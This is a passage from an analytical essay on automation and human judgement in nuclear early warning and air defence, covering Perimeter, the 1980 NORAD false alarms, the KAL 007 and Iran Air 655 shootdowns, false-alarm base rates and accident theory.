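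O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was exaggerated. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives a president more time to act. The nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo may threaten ports, but it cannot reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a problem, but pointed out that they had been one for decades.

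O'Brien also objected that an automated system would lack reliable information in a nuclear crisis, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and then start destroying them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the pieces are. O'Brien preferred simpler measures, such as mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, or sealed letters of instruction on submarines.

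Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, raised two further problems in an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019). The first was that engineers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulations, because no nuclear-armed country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. The second was automation bias. In one experiment that Field describes, pilots followed an automated fire warning and afterwards remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Horowitz worried that a future Petrov would not use his judgement, "or that there is no Petrov".

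AI has advanced enormously since 2019, so doubts about whether a computer could handle ambiguous data are now less convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that automated launch could now easily seem technically believable. But improving the models does not produce records of real nuclear attacks to test them on.

Lowther and McGiffin's best reply is that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, which would kill enormous numbers of Americans. This is true, but a faster launch would not stop the missiles already in flight. It would save lives almost entirely by deterring the attack, and American submarines at sea already provide much of that deterrence. The proposal was also more tentative than its title. They called AI "no panacea" and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the country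 chose.

### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Strangelove argued that nobody could doubt the doomsday machine's threat. Leaders may be too afraid to carry out a suicidal threat, but fear would not stop a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs), and published the final results in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version humans control the launch, while in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect the attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

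The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one under human control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | Support for defying the threat | Fear of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; strong opposition to defiance was 20 per cent, against 10.9 | Over 13 points higher |
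| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39 per cent in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first experiment included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The second left that sentence out, which may be why the effect on support for defiance became too uncertain to draw a conclusion from. Members of the public read one of the two versions, while the MPs read both in random order.

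Oddly, the MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The result may also be due to chance, since the nine-point difference is only about ten MPs, and this was the only one of the three comparisons in the table to show a clear difference for them.

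An explicit mention of nuclear weapons raised the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automation did. The 2025 version of the study also reports their answers to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Their average estimate was 34.3 per cent after that warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat, and 39.1 per cent after an automated nuclear threat.

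These results provide little evidence about whether a publicly known Perimeter would have deterred an attack. The Russian threat in the experiments is a bluff, and it is easy to imagine a leader abandoning it, so automation can reduce doubt that the threat would be carried out. But few people doubted that the Soviet Union would retaliate for a nuclear attack if it could. An American planner might have doubted that anyone would be alive to give the order, and the experiments did not test that kind of doubt.

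The scenario also told participants that the automated system existed, so they had no reason to question it. A real government would have to convince its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it would be unlikely to show them the source code, and that if automation makes threats more effective, governments have a reason to pretend to have it. The Soviet Union would have faced the same difficulty if it had announced Perimeter in 1985.

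### Medvedev and the submarines

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned the Dead Hand in public on 31 July 2025, though far more vaguely than Putin does in the experiments. He was arguing online with Donald Trump about the war in Ukraine. According to RFE/RL, Trump had cut Russia's deadline for stopping the war from 50 days to 10. On 28 July Medvedev wrote that each new ultimatum was a step towards war. He brought up the Dead Hand after Trump told him to watch his words.

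DW (2025) translates Medvedev's remark as a reminder of how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be, but TheBlaze uses "non-existent in nature" instead of "fabled". If TheBlaze's wording is closer to the Russian, Medvedev was making a sort of joke, hinting at the system while pretending it did not exist. In the same sentence he told Trump to remember his favourite films about "The Walking Dead".

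Trump responded as if he took it more seriously. On 1 August he announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case the statements were more than words (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, and the Navy declined to comment. Three days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the order down, saying that American submarines were always on combat duty (Mazurenko, *Kremlin spokesman says Russia is "very cautious" about nuclear weapons statements*, 2025).

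Jyri Lavikainen, a Finnish researcher, thought the American response was useful for deterring Russian nuclear threats (Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*). It is hard to tell whether the response deterred any threats, but it did not permanently stop Medvedev from making them. In November 2026 he wrote in a law journal that the massive use of non-nuclear weapons against Russia could make a "preventive nuclear attack" possible, according to Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*.

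According to the more reliable witnesses, Perimeter launches only after nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian soil, so it could not carry out that threat. That also makes it an odd thing to bring up in an argument about a deadline for Ukraine, because a retaliation system threatens only a government considering a first strike, and Trump had not threatened one.

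## Errors made with people in control: three contrasting cases

Yarynich defended Perimeter by saying that at least one person would still be involved, and Petrov's decision is the usual example of why that should help. But people also had full control in three Cold War incidents that went badly. In June 1980, American officers took 32 minutes to end a false alarm, although their sensors showed no attack. In September 1983, a Soviet pilot shot down a Korean airliner on his commanders' orders, killing 269 people. In July 1988, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, although the ship's computer had the correct data about the plane.

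### A faulty chip at NORAD

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, was the centre of the American warning system. It sent warnings to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, explains that the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four command posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's reports with what those sensors were detecting.

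NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a chip in the communications equipment began turning some of the zeros into 2s at random. The wrong digit may always have been a 2 because computers commonly store a digit as four bits, and one wrong bit turns 0000 into 0010, which is 2. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, and its staff had no way to see what they were sending out.

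Defence secretary Harold Brown described the first incident to President Jimmy Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

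| Eastern time | False data | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which has detected nothing (Hart and Goldwater only) |
| 02:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD reports all clear; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC sees 2,020 land-based missiles | No recorded response |
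| 02:37–02:40 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that have "already impacted" | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts; NORAD judges the data false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level |
| 02:51 | | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
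| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ends, and then SAC's alert |

NORAD then ran its computers in the same arrangement to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's six and the reserve centre's 2,020. An automatic check installed after the first alarm failed to catch the error. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note from that day, describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. SAC still sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first false display.

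### Why the alarm lasted 32 minutes

Officials thought the people had performed well. Brown told Carter that the duty officers had realised from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the sensor data on the same boards showed no sign of missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had reached this conclusion within minutes. The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. Hart and Goldwater judged that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part, and that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war.

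Podvig sees no good reason to call the conference at all if everyone knew the data were false, let alone to raise it to a higher level ten minutes later. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer raised it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that far too generous. The higher-level conference automatically set off further steps, including the launch of the Pacific Command's aircraft, so it was an odd way to end the incident.

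He concludes that procedures and the assumptions behind them outweighed the direct evidence. The planners had assumed the Soviet Union might attack at any minute and wrote checklists to match. The officers had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet gave great weight to a display of random numbers. No checklist had an option like "I don't trust this thing", and nobody felt able to add one.

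This fits SAC's behaviour especially well. Its duty officer was instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of missiles, so his own belief hardly mattered. The rule was defensible, since bombers need those few minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. But a person who must do the same thing whatever he concludes adds no protection at that step. A Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive states that staff everywhere had performed well and followed "established directives", and Podvig would agree that they followed the directives.

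The false report may also have gone further than Hart and Goldwater knew. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In Gates's account, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive dates this to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June. June is more likely, because the November alarm came in mid-morning in Washington, and 200 and 2,020 add up to roughly 2,200.

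In that earlier alarm, on 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a software test got into NORAD's live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Brown's account, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), puts the time needed to dismiss the warning at under six minutes, and the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* at eight. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed within a minute that the sensors did not support it. So a realistic simulation, visible at NORAD itself, took less time to deal with than a scattering of 2s. (The comparison flatters 1979 a little, because NORAD had given SAC an informal all-clear after three minutes in June.)

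None of this brought the United States close to launching missiles. But auditors from the GAO, which investigates government spending for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". One danger was that Soviet officers would see the bombers preparing and raise their own alert. When journalists asked about this danger in 1980, an American official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

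Both more automation and a different procedure would have helped. A simple program could have checked that each message leaving NORAD matched the data that went in, and NORAD added one afterwards. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD also stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages, gave its staff a display of what they were sending, and had its commander release every outgoing warning. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before he alerted the crews.

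### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Unlike the Americans on duty in June 1980, Soviet air-defence officers reached the wrong conclusion on 1 September 1983, even though a fighter pilot was close enough to see the other aircraft's lights.

The airliner, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, was 360 miles off course. Sayle (1993), in *Closing the File on Flight 007*, uses the plane's recorders to explain why. Three minutes after take-off, the captain set the autopilot to hold a compass heading, and it held that heading for more than five hours. He may have forgotten to switch to the inertial navigation system, which would have followed the planned route, or he may have switched when the plane was already too far from the route for the system to take over. In the second case, the only sign would have been two small panels glowing amber instead of green. Either way, the crew trusted the autopilot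 and did not notice that the plane was off course.

The plane crossed the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet fighters failed to intercept it. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby, and the Soviet officers assumed they were tracking that aircraft. By the time the airliner neared Sakhalin Island, they had marked it as military. About half an hour before the attack, commanders ordered their controllers to destroy it if it crossed the border again.

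Soviet forces made some attempts to identify the airliner. The pilot, Gennady Osipovich, reported that it was too dark to make out the type. Someone on the ground suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. Osipovich sent an electronic challenge and got no reply, but this proved little because the Soviet military system was not built to get answers from foreign airliners. He also flashed his lights and fired his cannon. The airliner's crew apparently noticed neither, and investigators could not establish how far away he was. Nobody called the plane on the international distress frequency.

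About nine minutes before the missiles hit, an officer said that the target might be a passenger aircraft. The reply was that it couldn't be one if it had no lights. It did have lights, and in the tapes that Sayle quotes, Osipovich tells his controller that they are flashing.

The Soviet government maintained that its pilots could not have known the plane was civilian, and that the plane had flown without navigation lights. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992) reproduces these statements from the Soviet archives. But in 1991 Osipovich told South Korean television that he had known he was firing at a commercial plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*. In an interview carried by The Spokesman-Review in 1996, he said he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a Boeing, but that "for me this meant nothing",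 because a civilian type could easily be converted for military use.

He may have remembered more than he actually saw. The recorded conversations suggest that he came no closer than four or five kilometres, too far to pick out individual windows in a darkened cabin. But he certainly saw the flashing lights and reported them. The commanders had enough information to doubt their identification of the aircraft, and some of them did.

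They were also running out of time, since the plane would soon be clear of Sakhalin. It had already escaped them once, over Kamchatka, and American military planes had been testing the border all year. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the intelligence historian Matthew Aid, who described the air-defence system that night as close to chaos, with wrong radar data and officers swearing at each other over the radio. The investigators, whose conclusions are reprinted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, linked the failure to identify the plane thoroughly to this shortage of time. They could not determine whether the plane was still in Soviet airspace when the missiles hit it.

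Automating more of the decision to fire would not have saved the passengers. The order depended on whether the plane had crossed a border, and a computer with the same rule would have fired too. More automatic identification might have helped, because Japanese military radar was receiving the airliner's civil transponder code and a Soviet receiver could have picked it up as well. A suspicious commander could have called the code a disguise, but he would have found it harder to ignore than one officer's doubt.

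The most helpful change would have been for commanders to require a call on the distress frequency and a positive identification before anyone fired, and to let the plane go if time ran out. Even if it had been an RC-135, it was leaving, and shooting it down could not have recovered anything it had already recorded.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the airliner.

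The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, which could track many aircraft at once and engage them automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, later compared the computer's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings showed the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots just before the launch. Crew members had reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet, flying faster and descending towards the ship, as an attacking jet might.

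The mistake began when the crew mislabeled the airliner after an operator picked up a transponder code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting only a civil code. The operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner moved away, and so read the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The signal was real but came from the wrong plane, much like the radar reflection that drew the S-200 missile to flight 1812.

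After that, people interpreted new information to fit the F-14 label. The display made this easy because its large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, an operator had to read a number off a small screen and compare it with an earlier one, during a gun battle. Some later analysts propose another cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft, so anyone who looked up the old number might have seen a plane that really was descending. That could explain the reports that the airliner was descending, but not the earlier F-14 label.

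There were chances to catch the mistake. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this. A crewman checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which was running late. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. On the nearby frigate *Sides*, which had much simpler equipment, the captain concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

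Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired at all.

A little more automation, such as an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, would have addressed the problem directly. Fogarty recommended a clearer display of altitude. Letting Aegis fire by itself is a more doubtful remedy. A rule that spared climbing aircraft might have saved the airliner, but the crew would have chosen the rules, and they had already labelled the contact an F-14. Less automation would have left them with the same wrong label and less data to correct it.

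Procedure mattered here too. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found that crews on American warships in the Gulf could not talk on the ordinary air-traffic control frequencies. With that ability, a crew might have learned from the controllers at Bandar Abbas what had just taken off.

### Too much trust and too little

The *Vincennes* is a poor example of automation bias, though writers often cite it as one. The computer was right about the altitude, and the crew erred by believing each other's mistaken reports of what it showed, not by rejecting it. A clearer example comes from the Iraq war of 2003, when an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

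The June 1980 case falls between the other two. The officers apparently did not believe the display, but for half an hour they acted as if it might be right.

The opposite error is unjustified distrust, when people ignore or switch off a machine that is working properly. On the *Stark*, an operator had turned off the sound of a radar-warning alarm that could alert him when a missile's radar locked on to the ship, because it went off so often that it distracted him.

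Distrust of this kind is hard to prevent when nearly every alarm is false. Hart and Goldwater reported that the American command posts held 3,850 conferences about possible missile warnings between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. None concerned a real attack on North America, so an officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would not have missed one.

Training people to doubt the machine reduces automation bias but makes this second error more likely. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real alarm. Hart and Goldwater raised a worse possibility, that stray data might enter the system just before a real attack. The officers had been good at recognising false data, but it was unclear whether they could have picked out real warning data mixed in with it.

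## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Soviet engineers gave their machines very different jobs, and the cases are easiest to compare side by side.

| System | Automated steps | What people decided, and when | Limits | How it failed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-15 | Homing on a radar echo over the last 11 km | Crew picked a contact and fired | Range of about 40 km | Hit merchant ships in 1971, fell for decoys in 1973 | Up to three merchant ships off Karachi; about 50 wasted missiles |
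| Granit | Probably choosing ships within a formation | Crew entered a position, target type and salvo size | Range of about 550 km | No known combat use | None known |
| A-35 and A-135 | Tracking, launch and guidance once the combat cycle began | Officers brought the system to readiness | Objects on a ballistic path near Moscow | Could not reliably tell warheads from decoys | Years of delay |
| S-200 | Homing on a reflected radar beam | Officers chose a target and fired | The beam, and a range of about 250 km | Hit an airliner far beyond its target drone | 78 deaths |
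| Drozd | Every step of each shot | Crew switched it on beforehand | Speed of the object; reach of a few metres | Endangered infantry near the tank | No reliable count |
| Oko | Recognising missile launches | Duty officer judged each alarm | No weapons attached; radar as a check | Reported five missiles that did not exist | No deaths |
| RYaN | Scoring the balance of power | Experts chose inputs and weights; leaders chose any response | No known link to war plans | Officers sent alarming reports they did not believe | No decision traced to the score |
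| Perimeter | Detecting explosions, passing on launch orders | Leaders switched it on; a bunker crew probably had to act too | Off in peacetime; several conditions to meet | Never used | None known |

Missiles far simpler than Perimeter or the A-135 caused all the confirmed deaths from errors listed in the table, and a person chose to fire each missile.

### Broken parts, bad rules and second chances

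In testing, the machines often failed because something broke. A valve or a radar receiver gave out during the System A trials, the engineers were watching, and they could fix it before the next attempt. The worst failures in service happened to equipment that apparently worked as built. The seekers off Karachi homed on real ships, the S-200 followed a real reflection, and Oko's sensor picked up real infrared light. (Oko's satellites also broke down constantly, but a dead satellite does not report an attack.)

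Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that accidents are now as likely to happen without a broken part as with one. In one of her examples, a navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a better-placed missile, which was live. The software was designed to make this switch, but apparently nobody involved knew that. Testing the missile and the software separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

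Some of the errors were also in sensing, while others were in rules. Oko's computers made a sensing error when they took sunlight for missiles. Off Karachi, the radar correctly showed a large ship, but Indian crews sank it by mistake because of a rule that any ship in those waters at night was probably an enemy. The distinction is a bit blurred, since Oko's software could also be called a bad rule for interpreting bright spots. But the two kinds of error need different remedies. A second sensor could have shown that Oko was detecting sunlight, whereas a second radar off Karachi would only have confirmed that there was a large ship.

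In old software, the same input produces the same output, and engineers can trace why, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out. This is an advantage because engineers can usually find a bad rule after an accident, as Soviet programmers did when they added a filter for reflections.

How much harm an error did depended mostly on whether anyone could still stop what followed. Oko made the most alarming error in the table and killed nobody, because its output was a message to an officer. Leaders could also switch Perimeter on and later stand it down, as long as the line to the General Staff worked. Nobody could recall a P-15 once it was launched. The S-200 was in between, because its crew could have switched off the beam if they had realised what was happening.

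Even a reversible step can do harm if the other side sees it. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state never meant to act, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing it is crossing an opponent's red line. A missile launched by a faulty circuit would be accidental escalation, while a precautionary bomber alert that convinced Moscow an attack was coming would be inadvertent.

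### Why most alarms are false

Warning systems are built to detect an event that almost never happens. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a thesis by an American naval officer, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. In those seven years, officers held 999 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats. Six went on to the next level, and none of the 999 concerned an actual attack.

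This is normal even with good equipment. Suppose that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 1,000. A thousand years contain about 365,000 days, so the sensor would give about 365 false alarms and one real one. The chance that any given alarm is real would be about 0.3 per cent.

A system could add a second sensor of the same quality and raise an alarm only on days when both report an attack. If their errors are independent, both will falsely report an attack on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. An alarm is then more likely to be real than false, but the pair will miss about two per cent of attacks instead of one.

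How much of this benefit survives in practice depends on how many false alarms come from a fault that affects both sensors.

| Arrangement (assumed figures) | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 365 | 0.3% |
| Two sensors, errors independent | 0.4 | 73% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 of each one's false alarms shared | 4 | 20% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 10 of each one's false alarms shared | 37 | 3% |

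If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, adding the second sensor reduces false alarms by a factor of ten instead of a thousand. A third sensor with the same weakness would reduce them by almost nothing more, so engineers would do better to look for the shared fault.

Marsh found a similar gain for the American system, assuming one serious false alarm a year and independent errors. If the president were willing to launch on evidence from one type of sensor, an accidental war might come after as little as a year. If radars and satellites both had to report the attack, the expected wait would be at least 19,467 years.

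Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, reports that Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, warned in 1987 that a fault shared by several sensors could defeat the whole system. Carter also expected the sensors to disagree routinely, because nobody had calibrated them closely enough against each other. Officers who insisted on perfect agreement might then dismiss a real attack. Still, some check is much better than none, and Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China's warning system probably lacks a second type of sensor to provide one.

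The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack is one in 100 on any given day. About 91 per cent of the single sensor's alarms would then be real, even though the sensor has not changed. Officers can reasonably trust an alarm more in a crisis, but doing so is very dangerous if they have misjudged the crisis. A system like RYaN could therefore have done harm without controlling any weapons, because a leader who had read months of alarming reports might have believed a false alarm that he would otherwise have dismissed.

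In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) model the United States and Russia on the assumption that both countries normally require two types of sensor to agree but accept one in a crisis. In the model, crises account for about half of the average risk of war through a false alarm, even though the two countries spend an average of only a little over half a day a year in crisis.

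### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Two schools of thought disagree about whether good management can make dangerous systems safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that his argument rests on two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, and he called such accidents "normal".

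Perrow argues that adding safety devices can make things worse because each one is another part that can fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A Soviet example is the self-destruct charges that destroyed 11 Oko satellites.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear weapons, using formerly classified archives. Hayes summarises one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, staff at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba. They had been running a software test that simulated such a launch when a real satellite appeared on the screen. Other radars that should have provided a check were not working. The warning reached Strategic Air Command, where staff learned it was false when nothing exploded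 in Florida.

High-reliability researchers, by contrast, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They concluded that a well-designed organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post that draws on Sagan's account of their work, lists their advice to leaders, which is to put safety first, train constantly, provide backups, learn from near misses, and let the people closest to a problem act on it.

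Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up too easily, because he considered backups the only engineering remedy, when engineers can often simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, defends backups, arguing that an earlier article exaggerated their pitfalls.

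The 1983 false alarm supports both schools. Sunlight, high cloud, an unusual orbit and immature software combined to cause it, which fits Perrow's account of accidents. It ended much as high-reliability researchers would recommend, because the officer nearest the problem knew the system well and used his judgement. The aftermath fits Sagan better. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, he writes that people's parochial interests limit how much an organisation learns from its near-accidents. Soviet investigators reprimanded Petrov and blamed assembly workers, though programmers did correct the software.

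The fatal accidents fit Perrow's theory less well. Neither the P-15 nor the S-200 was especially complex, and their accidents were not hard to foresee. But both were tightly coupled to their crews' decisions, because a mistake at launch led to an explosion within minutes and nobody stepped in. Tight coupling therefore explains more of the Soviet record than complexity does. Following ordinary high-reliability advice would also have helped, since someone could have closed the air route or checked the Indian ships' friend-or-foe codes before the raid.

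Perimeter, once activated, and the A-135 in battle would both be complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow's theory would predict the worst accidents there, but none is known. This is only weak evidence against his theory, because neither system has ever been used in war, and the military kept Perimeter switched off and the A-135's interceptors without warheads. Dulac and colleagues recommend this kind of loosening. RYaN's troubles had little to do with coupling or complexity. Its officers had plenty of time to send accurate reports, but their superiors rewarded alarming ones.

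### What the record leaves out

Secrecy makes the table misleading. Its emptiest rows are those for Granit and Perimeter, which could have done far more damage than a P-15. Outsiders would probably not have heard about a serious fault in either. Accidents are much easier to find when they left wreckage or foreign victims. The 1983 alarm left neither and stayed secret for years.

Researchers who estimate the risk of accidental war tend to use American data where Soviet data is missing. Barrett and colleagues use American false-alarm counts and assume that Soviet and Russian warning systems work much like American ones. That assumption is doubtful because Soviet engineers designed Oko so differently. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, assumes that each side had the same number of mishaps during crises.

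With so few cases, any estimate of the risk also depends heavily on how one classifies each one. Lundgren's model gives a 34.9 per cent chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the 1983 alarm, the figure falls to 14.6 per cent. Lundgren counts that alarm as a mistake by the Soviet command, which had set up error-prone equipment and expected its officers to believe it. Someone who thinks Petrov simply did his job, or that his superiors would have waited for the radars, should prefer a figure closer to 14.6 per cent.

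Memoirists often want to defend their own work, but memoirs also have a less obvious bias. The stories that survive probably make human judgement look too good compared with machines, because someone who stops a disaster has a story that journalists want to hear, while an automatic check that discards a false signal leaves no witness and perhaps no record. Accident inquiries may have the opposite bias, since it is often easier to blame an operator than a design.

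The most serious gap is that a nuclear war caused by error might have left no historians to record it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows how this could distort estimates. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period, and that humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of every 100 possible histories, 50 have no catastrophe and five have one with survivors. The catastrophe therefore appears in only five, or about nine per cent, of the 55 histories with anyone left to study them. People who judged the danger from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

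If the chance of survival were 90 per cent, the factor would be less than 1.1. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. A nuclear war would probably have left many people alive, including some historians, so the correction for the Cold War should be modest. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates in the way survivorship does.

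Leveson attributes the fact that no false alarm led to a loss mostly to conservative engineering. She may be right, but 44 years of Cold War without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was low. Barrett and colleagues' estimates of the yearly chance of such a war run from about one in 5,000 to one in 14, with an average of two per cent. At two per cent a year, the chance of getting through 44 years without one would have been 41 per cent. At one in 5,000, it would have been 99 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk a hundredfold therefore makes the peaceful outcome only about two and a half times as likely.

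## How far the Soviet cases apply to today's weapons

The Cold War cases are few and old, so they are a good guide only to modern weapons that do a similar job in a similar way. Attack drones in Ukraine resemble the P-15, because a person picks the target and the weapon steers itself at the end of its flight. The American Patriot system resembles the defences around Moscow, because its software classifies objects by how they fly. Software that ranks targets or summarises intelligence shares some of RYaN's weaknesses, but that comparison is much looser.

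### Drones that finish an attack alone

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually steers it by watching video from a camera in its nose. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming near the target or because the drone drops behind trees or hills. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and a small computer on the drone follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link is lost.

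The timing is also similar to that of a P-15 attack. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers its last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and the P-15's seeker worked for a little over half a minute. But a P-15 crew firing at long range chose a radar contact about two minutes before impact, whereas a drone pilot chooses an object on video seconds before impact. The Indian crew that sank the *Venus Challenger* did not know what they had hit. A drone pilot would at least have seen the ship on video, though the picture from a cheap camera at night might not have helped much.

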